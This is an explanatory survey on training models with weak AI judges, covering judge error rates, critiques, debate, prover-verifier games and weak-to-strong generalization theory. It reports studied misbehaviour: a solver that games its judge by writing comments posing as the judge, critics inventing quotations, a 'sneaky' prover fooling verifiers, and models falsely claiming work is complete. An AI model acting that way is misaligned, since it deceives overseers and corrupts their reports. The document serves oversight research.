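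An informed judge was only about one point better than no judge here. The models already had the instruction and could reread it, so the judge had little to add. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, performed somewhat better when informed and did about as much harm when uninformed.

The same paper qualifies the advice to put the correct answer into a criterion. Giving the judge the correct answer worked better than giving it the source text on questions with a single right answer, but it worked badly on news summaries. A judge with the article had a balanced accuracy of 76.9%, and adding a good human-written summary lowered this to 61.8%, because the judge rejected true sentences that the human summary left out. For the lease, "six months' notice" belongs in the criterion, but adding a reference summary of the whole lease could make the judge less accurate.

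A judge may not need to read all 40 pages. In another test, on answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. This works for checking what a summary contains, but it wouldn't reveal that the summary leaves out the rent increase, because none of the summary's claims would be close to the source's sentences about rent.

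### From one criterion to the whole rubric

A judge's errors add up over a rubric just as a model's failures do. A single request in AdvancedIF has 7.44 criteria on average. If a judge is right on each with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is

*p*^7.44.

A judge with 90% accuracy per criterion would get about 46% of rubrics entirely right. At 65% accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B's level on the easy set of RubricEval, it would get about 4% entirely right. To reach 90% of rubrics, a judge would need to be right on 98.6% of criteria.

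Real errors aren't independent. A judge that misreads a response may get several criteria wrong together, so its mistakes fall in fewer rubrics and it gets more rubrics entirely right. The 65% also comes from disputed criteria. For both reasons, 4% is too low an estimate for everyday use, but a judge that seems decent on single criteria can still be poor on whole rubrics.

How much this matters depends on which errors the judge makes. Suppose a response passes only if the judge approves every criterion, as in AdvancedIF. Here are three imaginary judges, again with 7.44 criteria and independent errors:

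| Judge | Met criteria approved | Unmet criteria rejected | Fully faithful response passes | Response with one unmet criterion passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90% | 90% | 46% | 5% |
| Lenient | 98% | 60% | 86% | 35% |
| Harsh | 60% | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The lenient and harsh judges both have a balanced accuracy of 79%, but they would affect training very differently. The harsh one approves almost nothing, so the model would rarely get a reward to learn from. The lenient one rewards most good responses, but also about a third of those that miss one thing the user asked for. Giving partial credit for each criterion would let the model learn more from the harsh judge, but it would also reward incomplete work.

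### Random and systematic errors

Two judges with the same rates of false credits and false rejections can still differ in whether their errors are random or systematic, which matters for training. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory, where random errors vary when the same measurement is repeated, while systematic errors lean in a consistent direction.

Take a judge that is wrong 35% of the time, purely at random. It approves a response that meets the criterion 65% of the time and one that fails it 35% of the time. Following the instruction still earns more reward on average, so training still pushes the right way, only with a fainter signal. More verdicts can make up for this. The number needed to tell the two kinds of response apart equally clearly is proportional to

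*p*(1 − *p*) / (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right 65% of the time needs about 18 times as many verdicts as one that is right 90% of the time. That is expensive but possible.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't help with a systematic error. Imagine a judge that is right 90% of the time, except that it approves 95% of failing responses that end by assuring the user that every requirement is met. It approves only 90% of responses that do what the user asked, so a failing response with this assurance is rewarded more often than a correct one. If few responses contain such an assurance at first, the judge will score close to 90% in a test before training. Training then makes the assurance common, and the judge's accuracy falls. A developer therefore needs to repeat the test on fresh responses during training (a later section covers the accuracy of judges used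 as reward sources).

Running the judge several times reveals only its random errors. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so most of its mistakes will recur every time. Majority voting, likewise, can correct only random errors. When Wen, Niu and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from GLM-4.6, its rankings of responses came closer to the human ones, but using seven or nine verdicts brought no further improvement.

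Different judges may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that they're right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting rubrics for clarity led five judges to agree more often with each other, but not with people.

It helps to sort the judge's errors by type of criterion and response. On RubricEval, GPT-4o was right on 79% of criteria about tone but only 61% of those about the order of items, which a program could often check instead. Lee and colleagues found that judges usually marked partly met criteria as fully met. Training on those verdicts would give a model full credit for doing only part of what the user asked.

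## Helping the weak judge with critiques, debate and tools

A judge often gives false credit because it never noticed the problem. For example, a judge who hasn't read a lease might approve a strong model's summary that leaves out a rent increase. If a second copy of the model reads the lease and writes, "The summary omits clause 14, which doubles the rent after a year," even a judge who knows nothing about leases can check this by reading clause 14.

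Critiques, debate and tools rely on flaws being easier to recognise than to find. A judge might have to read 40 pages to find an omission, but could confirm it in a minute once it has been pointed out. The help fails when the judge can't or doesn't check a claim and accepts it because it sounds right. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on reading questions, maths and code, where they can score the judge's verdicts against correct answers. They have hardly tested them on instruction following.

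### Critiques

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a request and a response and comments on quoted parts of the response. One request was for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a folder with a similar name would pass this check. A judge might never think of this, but once it is pointed out, the judge can quickly see that "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

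To produce training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those ratings to train the critic with RLHF. The raters knew which bug a good critique should mention, so their ratings drew on known correct answers.

Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% on naturally occurring ones. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code, but they still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did, mainly because they made fewer comments.

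CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques contained more real bugs and more invented ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, they often deleted comments. The edited critiques were more thorough than the ones people wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. This suggests that a competent judge can filter out some bad criticism. However, the experiment scored the critiques and didn't measure how much reading them improves the accuracy of a judge's verdicts.

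### One adviser

A judge can also ask a single model to argue for an answer and then question the model, a method researchers call *consultancy*. They hope that a wrong answer is harder to defend under questioning than a right one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in this situation.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each question had two possible answers. The consultant had the story and argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. With the consultant's help, model judges chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 48% without it, and human judges 78% of the time, compared with 60%. Most of the human judges' mistakes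 happened because they failed to get the consultant to quote the passages that counted against its answer. Selecting the most persuasive of several candidate arguments made model judges less accurate.

Assigning the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than it would in practice, where a model usually defends the answer it would have chosen. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for its own choice. That choice was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but the judge was about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

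### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks one. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which would give the copy arguing for the truth an advantage.

Khan and colleagues ran debates on the same stories, with three rounds and at most 150 words per argument.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge has the story |
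|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

Here, selecting more persuasive arguments made model judges more accurate, because it helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than its opponent. But the best model judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters, so it was weaker than them only because it couldn't see the story.

A real weak judge may have all the information and still not understand it. Kenton and colleagues tested both this situation and the one where the judge can't see some of the information, using nine tasks and four judges, some of them much less capable than the debaters. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy throughout. It clearly improved on the judge's unaided verdicts only when the judge couldn't see the text, and even then, giving the judge the text worked better. Where nothing was hidden,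 as in maths and logic, debate helped weaker judges slightly or not at all, and the weakest one did better alone. For the lease, this means showing it to the judge before arranging a debate.

### One critique or a whole debate

Results with newer models are better, though uneven. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a looser kind of debate. A strong model answers, and a critic (the same model) agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. Both can then write rebuttals before a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The team's June update, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), added maths. The scores below are F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers.

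| Task | Strong model / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
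| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

A single critique worked about as well as a full debate. It raised the score by 7 to 19 points in the first four rows, compared with showing the judge only the answer, and made little difference in the others. The team counts five successes because it compares debate with consultancy rather than with the answer alone. In the last row, debate beat consultancy only because consultancy made the judge less accurate, and the judge did no better with debate than without help.

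Elasky and colleagues found that their original five pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote, and failed otherwise. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It mostly summarised the critique instead.

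When debate helped, it was mainly by getting judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy, and they rejected about as many correct ones. This is useful for training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards bad work.

A wrong critique can badly mislead the judge. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The cases the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. Even so, the researchers think their judges largely accepted the critic's view without checking it, although the prompts told them to check.

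Eight pairings are too few to establish a rule, and in February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful benefit from debate with two other pairings. A commenter on the June update objected that this is a "scaffolded grader" rather than a debate because the critic is free to agree. The team accepted that the format wasn't adversarial, so the results provide no evidence about critics rewarded in training for winning.

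### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train with such a reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style maths problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was right. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the strong model also acted as a critic, whose reward was 1 minus the solver's. The judge was only modestly weaker and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The researchers used the correct answers to score the results and to train a separate comparison model.

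Without a critic, the solver learned to game the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. One of its tricks was to write comments posing as the judge or the critic, which it did about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%. (The researchers say the critic recovered 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the run without a critic, whereas PGR starts from the judge's own accuracy.) The two-point gain is small, and the stability matters more, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

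The critic gamed the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to at most 150 words. In one prompt, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came from defeating the solver, so it learned to attack them anyway. When the researchers further weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic often invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply helped here, although rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments without training.

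Other evidence on training is mixed. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that models trained to debate came to use more evidence from the text. Models trained as consultants repeated themselves more and learned arguments that convinced their own judge but not other models.

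### Answers written to be checked

Instead of adding a critic, a developer can train the strong model to write answers that a weak judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school maths in repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
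3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.
4. The verifier trains again, now with the new solutions, and becomes harder to fool.

As training progressed, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became more robust to attacks. People under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, though they had not taken part in the training. This result supports the method's assumption that a hurried person can check what a small model can check.

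But the same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training against a small verifier can thus also produce errors that are harder for people to spot, so the developer must make sure the deployed model behaves like the helpful prover. The procedure also needs correct answers throughout training, because they determine which solutions earn each prover a reward. For tasks where nobody has the answers, developers have to hope that the clear style carries over.

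A checkable format isn't enough by itself. In the 2026 maths experiment, Kenton and colleagues also asked the solver for short numbered steps, without using a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. The equivalent for the lease would be a clause number after every statement in the summary, which wouldn't reveal an omission.

### Tools

Tools can settle some points without relying on the judge's ability. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the judge was told to trust only those. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence like this. A genuine quotation can still mislead, for example if a debater quotes a clause of a lease and leaves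 out the exception that follows it.

Running code lets a judge test a critic's claim directly. A good critique of a program often names an input that makes the program fail, so the judge can run the program on that input instead of working through it by hand. This would help the weaker judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, which made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. But the judge has to know what to run. In a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, students judging programs could write and run their own tests, but they still approved many programs that didn't work.

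A coding benchmark's tests can also fail to match its task descriptions, so a program can pass without doing the task described. Elasky and colleagues found such mismatches in one benchmark while examining debate transcripts.

A search tool has a similar limit. The judge would be able to confirm the rent increase in seconds by searching the lease for "rent", but only after a critic or a rubric has flagged rent as something to check.

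### How far this carries over to instructions

CriticGPT's experiment is the closest of these to instruction following, because its requests came from real users and could contain requirements such as keeping a program inside one folder. The others were about whether an answer was correct. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model's critiques raised a stronger model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 61.6% to 72.1%. However, the critiques went to the strong model so it could revise its answers, not to a judge.

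Rubrics make it easier to apply the results on question answering, because a criterion can be a yes-or-no question about a text, much like the reading questions. If the criterion is "Does the summary start with the landlord's right to end the lease?", one copy of a model can argue that it does and another that it doesn't. A critic can also raise a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, a critic that has read the lease might mention the rent increase even if no criterion covers it.

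Questions of intent are harder to judge. Suppose a critic objects that the summary spends a sentence on parking. No test or quotation from the lease can settle whether the partner cares about parking. In the maths experiment, the critic learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely persuaded the judge. Ordinary requests are far more ambiguous than maths problems, so quibbles would probably succeed more often. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

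### Combining help with generalisation

Researchers have mostly studied weak-to-strong generalization and help for the judge separately, partly because a judge at the level of GPT-2 can't follow a debate. Experiments with debate need a more capable judge, which narrows the gap between judge and student.

The main argument for combining critiques with training on a weak judge's labels is that they can correct different errors. A student trained on many labels may overcome the judge's random errors, but systematic ones, such as approving every lease summary that leaves out the rent increase, are much harder to overcome. A critique that points out the rent increase in clause 14 lets the judge correct those labels before the student trains on them.

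Helping the judge and training a student on the judge's unaided labels should also serve as baselines for each other. Suppose debate raises a judge's accuracy from 70% to 75%, but a student trained on the unaided labels reaches 80%. Debate would be worth adding only if a student trained on the aided judge's labels did better than 80%. A fair test would therefore measure accuracy on the same task for the judge alone, the judge with help, a student trained on the unaided labels, and a student trained on the aided labels.

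Lang, Huang and Li (2025) made part of this comparison in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debated each example for three turns. The researchers trained four weak 7-billion-parameter judges on ground truth, giving each one transcripts from a different set of debates. They then averaged the judges' verdicts and used them as labels to train the 14-billion-parameter model.

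| Task | Unaided judge | Student, unaided labels | Student, debate-aided labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Chat preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

PGR rises from 0.44 to 0.76 on science questions and from 0.35 to 0.70 on chat preferences, but the gaps between the weak and ceiling models are so narrow that these gains amount to about one percentage point of accuracy or less. Chat preferences are the task closest to instruction following, but even the ceiling model barely beat chance on them, so that result provides almost no evidence about debate.

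Most of the gain also depended on using four judges with four different debates. With a single debate-aided judge, the student did at most 0.2 points better than with unaided labels. Lang and colleagues confirm that the two approaches can work together, but the benefit was small and the method is expensive.

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), a weak model reads the debaters' final explanations and labels the data itself. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Li and colleagues have the strong model prepare a small decision tree for each example, and the weak model picks the points in it that matter for its verdict. They report that this works on six preference datasets.

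Combining the approaches could also backfire. The critic and the student are often copies of the same model, so they probably share blind spots. If the judge mostly repeats the critic's view, its remaining errors will be the strong model's own, which the student is least able to correct. An unaided judge makes more mistakes, but the student may be able to correct more of them. Using a critic from a different model family might reduce the overlap. Elasky and colleagues, whose critics and judges all came from the same family, planned to test this.

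## When a model can learn more than its weak labels contain

A student that reproduced its weak labels exactly would be no better than its judge. To improve on the judge, it has to differ from the labels mostly where they are wrong. But the data doesn't mark which labels are wrong, and training penalises the student for differing from a label whether the label is right or wrong. Theorists have worked out some conditions under which these differences still bring the student closer to the truth.

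### Disagreement with the judge

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, where the answer is a number. Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 5 for how well they follow an instruction, and a developer trains a strong model to predict those scores. The theorem compares three average squared differences:

student's error ≤ judge's error − disagreement

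The errors are squared differences from the correct scores, and the disagreement is the squared difference that remains between student and judge after training. If the judge's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22. The typical miss is the square root of the error, so it falls from about 0.55 points for the judge to at most 0.47 for the student.

In the proof, each possible way of scoring is a point. The ways the student can learn form a region that contains the correct scores, and training moves the student to the point in that region nearest the judge. In the triangle formed by the student, the judge and the correct scores, the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step towards the correct scores would bring the student closer to the judge, but the student is already as close as it can get. The inequality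 then follows from Pythagoras.

The student's disagreement with the judge helps here because it comes from the part of the judge's scoring that the student can't represent. The student can represent the correct scores, so that part is the judge's error.

This depends on several assumptions. The student must be able to learn the correct scores, and training must find the best possible fit to the judge across all examples, not just a sample. If the student can learn two scoring rules, it must also be able to learn any blend of them. This last assumption holds when fine-tuning changes only the model's last layer, but not in general when it changes the whole network.

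A second theorem allows for limited data and a student that can only approximate the correct scores, but it adds error terms to the bound. If the student's best approximation has an error of 0.01, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to the square root, 0.1, which could easily exceed a gain of 0.08. Halving the terms for limited data takes 16 times as many labels.

A large disagreement is not a good sign by itself. A badly trained student that scores at random also disagrees with its judge.

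Developers can measure how much the student disagrees with the judge without having correct answers, but they can't determine the student's gain from disagreement alone. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two situations that have the same judge scores and the same student scores, so the disagreement is 1 in both. In one, the student's error is 3 lower than the judge's. In the other, it is 1 higher, because the judge was right about something the student couldn't express. Developers can tell the two cases apart with a few correct labels.

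For the linear students they analyse, Li and Cai also find that a student filters out judge errors it can't express and fully inherits the ones it can. In one example, two sets of judges both have an average error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 or 6 depending on which kind of error dominates, so the most accurate judge is not always the best one to learn from.

Verdicts and preferences are classifications rather than scores. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual measure of fit for classifiers and reward models. For students that don't meet the blending assumption, it proves a similar result for combinations of several strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. The gain is still in cross-entropy, though, which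 can improve without the student getting more verdicts right.

### How correct labels can outweigh wrong ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) deals with verdicts directly. Its judge for film reviews is very weak. It calls a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no verdict.

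This judge would label "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive and "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. A student that recognises the two as paraphrases and classifies them the same way can't match both labels. If most paraphrases of these reviews carry the correct label, the student fits the data best by classifying the first review as negative, despite its label.

A student can correct wrong labels only if the wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student usually makes the same prediction for neighbours. A student that only counts words fails the second condition. It can reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

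For a student that always treats neighbours alike and fits the weak labels reasonably well, the theorem gives

student's error ≤ disagreement + *α*(1 − 1.5*c*),

where *α* is the judge's error rate and *c* measures how well connected the correctly and wrongly labelled examples are. (Roughly, any sizeable share *p* of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least a share *cp* of the wrongly labelled ones.) With a judge error of 20%, a disagreement of 20% and *c* = 0.9, the student's error is at most 13%. Disagreement counts against the student in this formula. The improvement comes from the connections between examples, and without them the bound is worse than the judge's own error.

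The researchers tested this with a simple classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model. They used correct labels to measure the connections and the errors, but not to train the student.

| Reviews | Connection *c* | Judge's error | Predicted limit | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, as the theory predicted. It also did better than chance on reviews containing neither word, with error rates of 16% and 29%, although it had no labels for them. A weak judge can therefore skip cases it is unsure about, and the student may still learn them from similar ones.

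### What pretraining has to supply

Both theories assume that the student can already represent the task in useful ways. Yao and colleagues examine where these representations come from. In their mathematical model, a strong student starting from random settings fails to learn a hard concept even from correct labels, so it does worse than the weak judge. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models. The checkpoints began to surpass their judges only later in pretraining, and the transition was fairly sharp. Success correlated with how far a model represented concepts as simple directions in its internal activity.

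*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. With few examples or noisy rewards, success depended largely on the model's pretraining and on whether its written reasoning supported its answers before reinforcement learning began. If a model's reward stops rising while its performance on other tasks stays flat, the paper recommends improving the model's earlier training instead of running reinforcement learning longer.

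The gain can be large under favourable conditions. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse simple networks in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the judge's. Cutting the judge's error to a tenth therefore cuts the student's to about a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the same kind of student doesn't improve at all.

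### Learning to predict the judge

A strong model may have a good representation of whether a response follows the instruction and still not use that representation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. People watch the diamond through a camera, but a sufficiently clever plan could swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. A model that correctly predicts what the camera will show after such a plan must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers want to train the model to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

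They can train it on simple cases in which people know what happened, but two different ways of answering fit that data. A *direct translator* reports what the model represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers as long as people judge the training cases correctly, and differ only when a plan fools the viewer. For instruction following, the translator would report whether the response did what the user asked, and the simulator would predict whether the judge would approve it.

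If the judge makes predictable mistakes in training, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator, because it reproduces those mistakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if the judge's mistakes are learnable, every "robustly capable" model simulates the judge. They define such a model as one that does as well as possible on the training objective, here the judge's approval, in every situation. Real students fall short of that, so the proof doesn't rule out the corrections that Lang and colleagues observed.

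The second theorem covers a judge that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training based only on the model's behaviour then can't guarantee an honest model, because an honest translator and a model that simulates the judge would both behave perfectly in training. The theorem doesn't show that simulation is likely. Training might still favour the translator, for example if it is simpler to learn.

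Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, show how training a model to imitate weaker answers can go wrong even for a simple instruction. To teach GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, they fine-tuned it on answers from the much smaller Falcon 7B. One of these answers was in good pirate style but named the wrong film actor. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 answered a request for rhymes in pirate talk but without any rhymes. When they instead put some of the weak answers in the prompt and asked the original GPT-3.5 to write new ones, it kept the style and named the right actor. They then trained on the rewritten answers.

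In their theory, plain fine-tuning on a biased judge's labels helps little, which seems to contradict Charikar and colleagues. The results differ because the student in their theory can represent the judge's bias exactly. Its disagreement with the judge can then fall to zero, in which case the disagreement theorem guarantees only that the student will be no worse than the judge. A more capable student can therefore represent more of the judge's mistakes as well as more of the truth.

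### Why more weak labels can make this worse

Every predictable mistake in the labels is evidence for the simulator. As a rough illustration, suppose training starts out favouring the translator by a million to one, and each such mistake cuts those odds by a factor of ten. Six mistakes cancel the advantage. If the judge makes one in every hundred labels, that takes about 600 labels, and every further batch pushes towards the simulator. (Purely random mistakes don't have this effect, because the simulator can't predict them either.)

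Christiano and colleagues make the same point about error rates. If the translator can be learned from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is low enough. If it takes a billion examples, the rate has to be far lower. They suggest leaving out labels the judge isn't confident about, having an AI critic point out how the judge might be wrong, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the student.

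Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find a related effect in simple linear models. A student trained on too few weak labels learns too little, and one trained on too many inherits the judge's noise. The judge is itself a model trained on noisy data, so its noise is a fixed pattern that the student can learn. They cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which the gain over the judge also disappeared as labels were added. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's second setting, where the student's size limits how much of the judge's error it can absorb, more labels help.

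### A judge that believes every claim of completion

Suppose users ask a model to translate 40 product descriptions into French. The criterion is whether all 40 are translated. The judge approves any response that confidently states that the work is complete, and counts the descriptions only when a response lacks such a statement.

Of 1,000 responses, 800 are complete and 200 are not. If 60 of the incomplete ones claim to be complete, the judge gets those 60 wrong and everything else right. The table shows the results for a student that fits these labels as closely as it can. A score above 0.5 counts as approval. Errors and disagreements are average squared differences, with met coded as 1 and not met as 0.

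| What the student can use | False claims | Judge's error | Disagreement | Student's error | Judge's wrong verdicts | Student's wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the work is complete | 60 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.018 | 60 | 0 |
| Only whether the work is complete | 140 | 0.140 | 0.042 | 0.098 | 140 | 200 |
| Completeness and claims | 60 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 | 60 | 60 |

In the first row, the student has to give every incomplete response the same score. The judge approved 60 of them and rejected 140, so the best-fitting score is 0.3, and the student rejects them all. The correct labels on incomplete responses without a claim outweigh the wrong labels on those with one.

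In the second row, most incomplete responses make the claim, so most of their labels are wrong. The student gives all 200 a score of 0.7 and approves them. Its squared error still falls by exactly the disagreement, as the theorem requires, but it gets 60 more verdicts wrong than the judge.

The third row is the most worrying for a strong language model, because it can easily recognise a claim of completion. The rule "approve if the work is complete or the response says it is" fits all 1,000 labels. With 50 labels, about three would contradict the correct rule, and the student might treat them as noise. With 1,000 labels, 60 contradict it, all for responses that claim completion, so the pattern is easy to detect.

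A developer who suspects this weakness can delete claims of completion from the responses before the judge and the student see them. The judge then has to count the translated descriptions, and the student has no claims to learn from. The developer can also test a trained student by adding a claim to an incomplete response or removing one. This doesn't change the number of translated descriptions, so the student's verdict shouldn't change either. The developer can run this test without knowing the correct verdict. To find a weakness that nobody suspects, someone has to count the translated descriptions in a sample of the responses the judge approved.

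## Training a stronger judge from the weak judge's labels

A developer can first train a strong model on the weak judge's labels to make a better judge, then use its scores to train a model to follow instructions. This lets the developer test the new judge against some expert verdicts before rewarding any model for satisfying it.

### The procedure

Burns and colleagues ran the standard experiment on chat responses, using people's recorded preferences as the ground truth. They split a set of comparisons in half, trained the weak judge on one half and had it label the other. Each label is a probability, such as 0.7 that response B is better, so the student is also trained on the judge's confidence.

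The researchers turned the strong model into a judge by replacing the layer that predicts the next piece of text with one that outputs a single score. They then trained this student for one pass over the weak judge's labels, so that the differences between its scores matched the weak judge's probabilities. They trained the ceiling model on recorded preferences instead. If the weak judge is a person, a developer can compare the student with a ceiling model only on examples that experts can settle.

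Even the ceiling model only predicts which response people liked, which may not be the one that did what the user asked.

### What plain training recovers

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude. Besides chat preferences, the researchers used chess puzzles and 22 language datasets. They turned the language datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct.

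| Task | PGR with plain training | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak judges, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest judges, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | Models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the responses' text |

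A PGR of 0.1 is very small. If the judge is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, the student reaches 61%.

Burns and colleagues don't settle why results were so much worse on preferences than on the language datasets, but another of their experiments suggests a possible reason. On seven of the language datasets, they gave the models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. The largest models often did about as well this way as after fine-tuning on correct labels. Their ability on these tasks was evidently easy to bring out, perhaps because the pretraining text contained similar questions. Whether a response fits one person's particular request is a less familiar kind of question, so the ability to judge it may be harder to bring out.

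In the chess results, some students trained on a much weaker judge's labels chose worse moves than the same model did without fine-tuning. PGR can miss this loss because it compares the student with its judge, so a student can have a positive PGR and still have lost ability. For instruction following, this means comparing the student with the strong model prompted to act as a judge, to check whether training on the weak labels made it worse.

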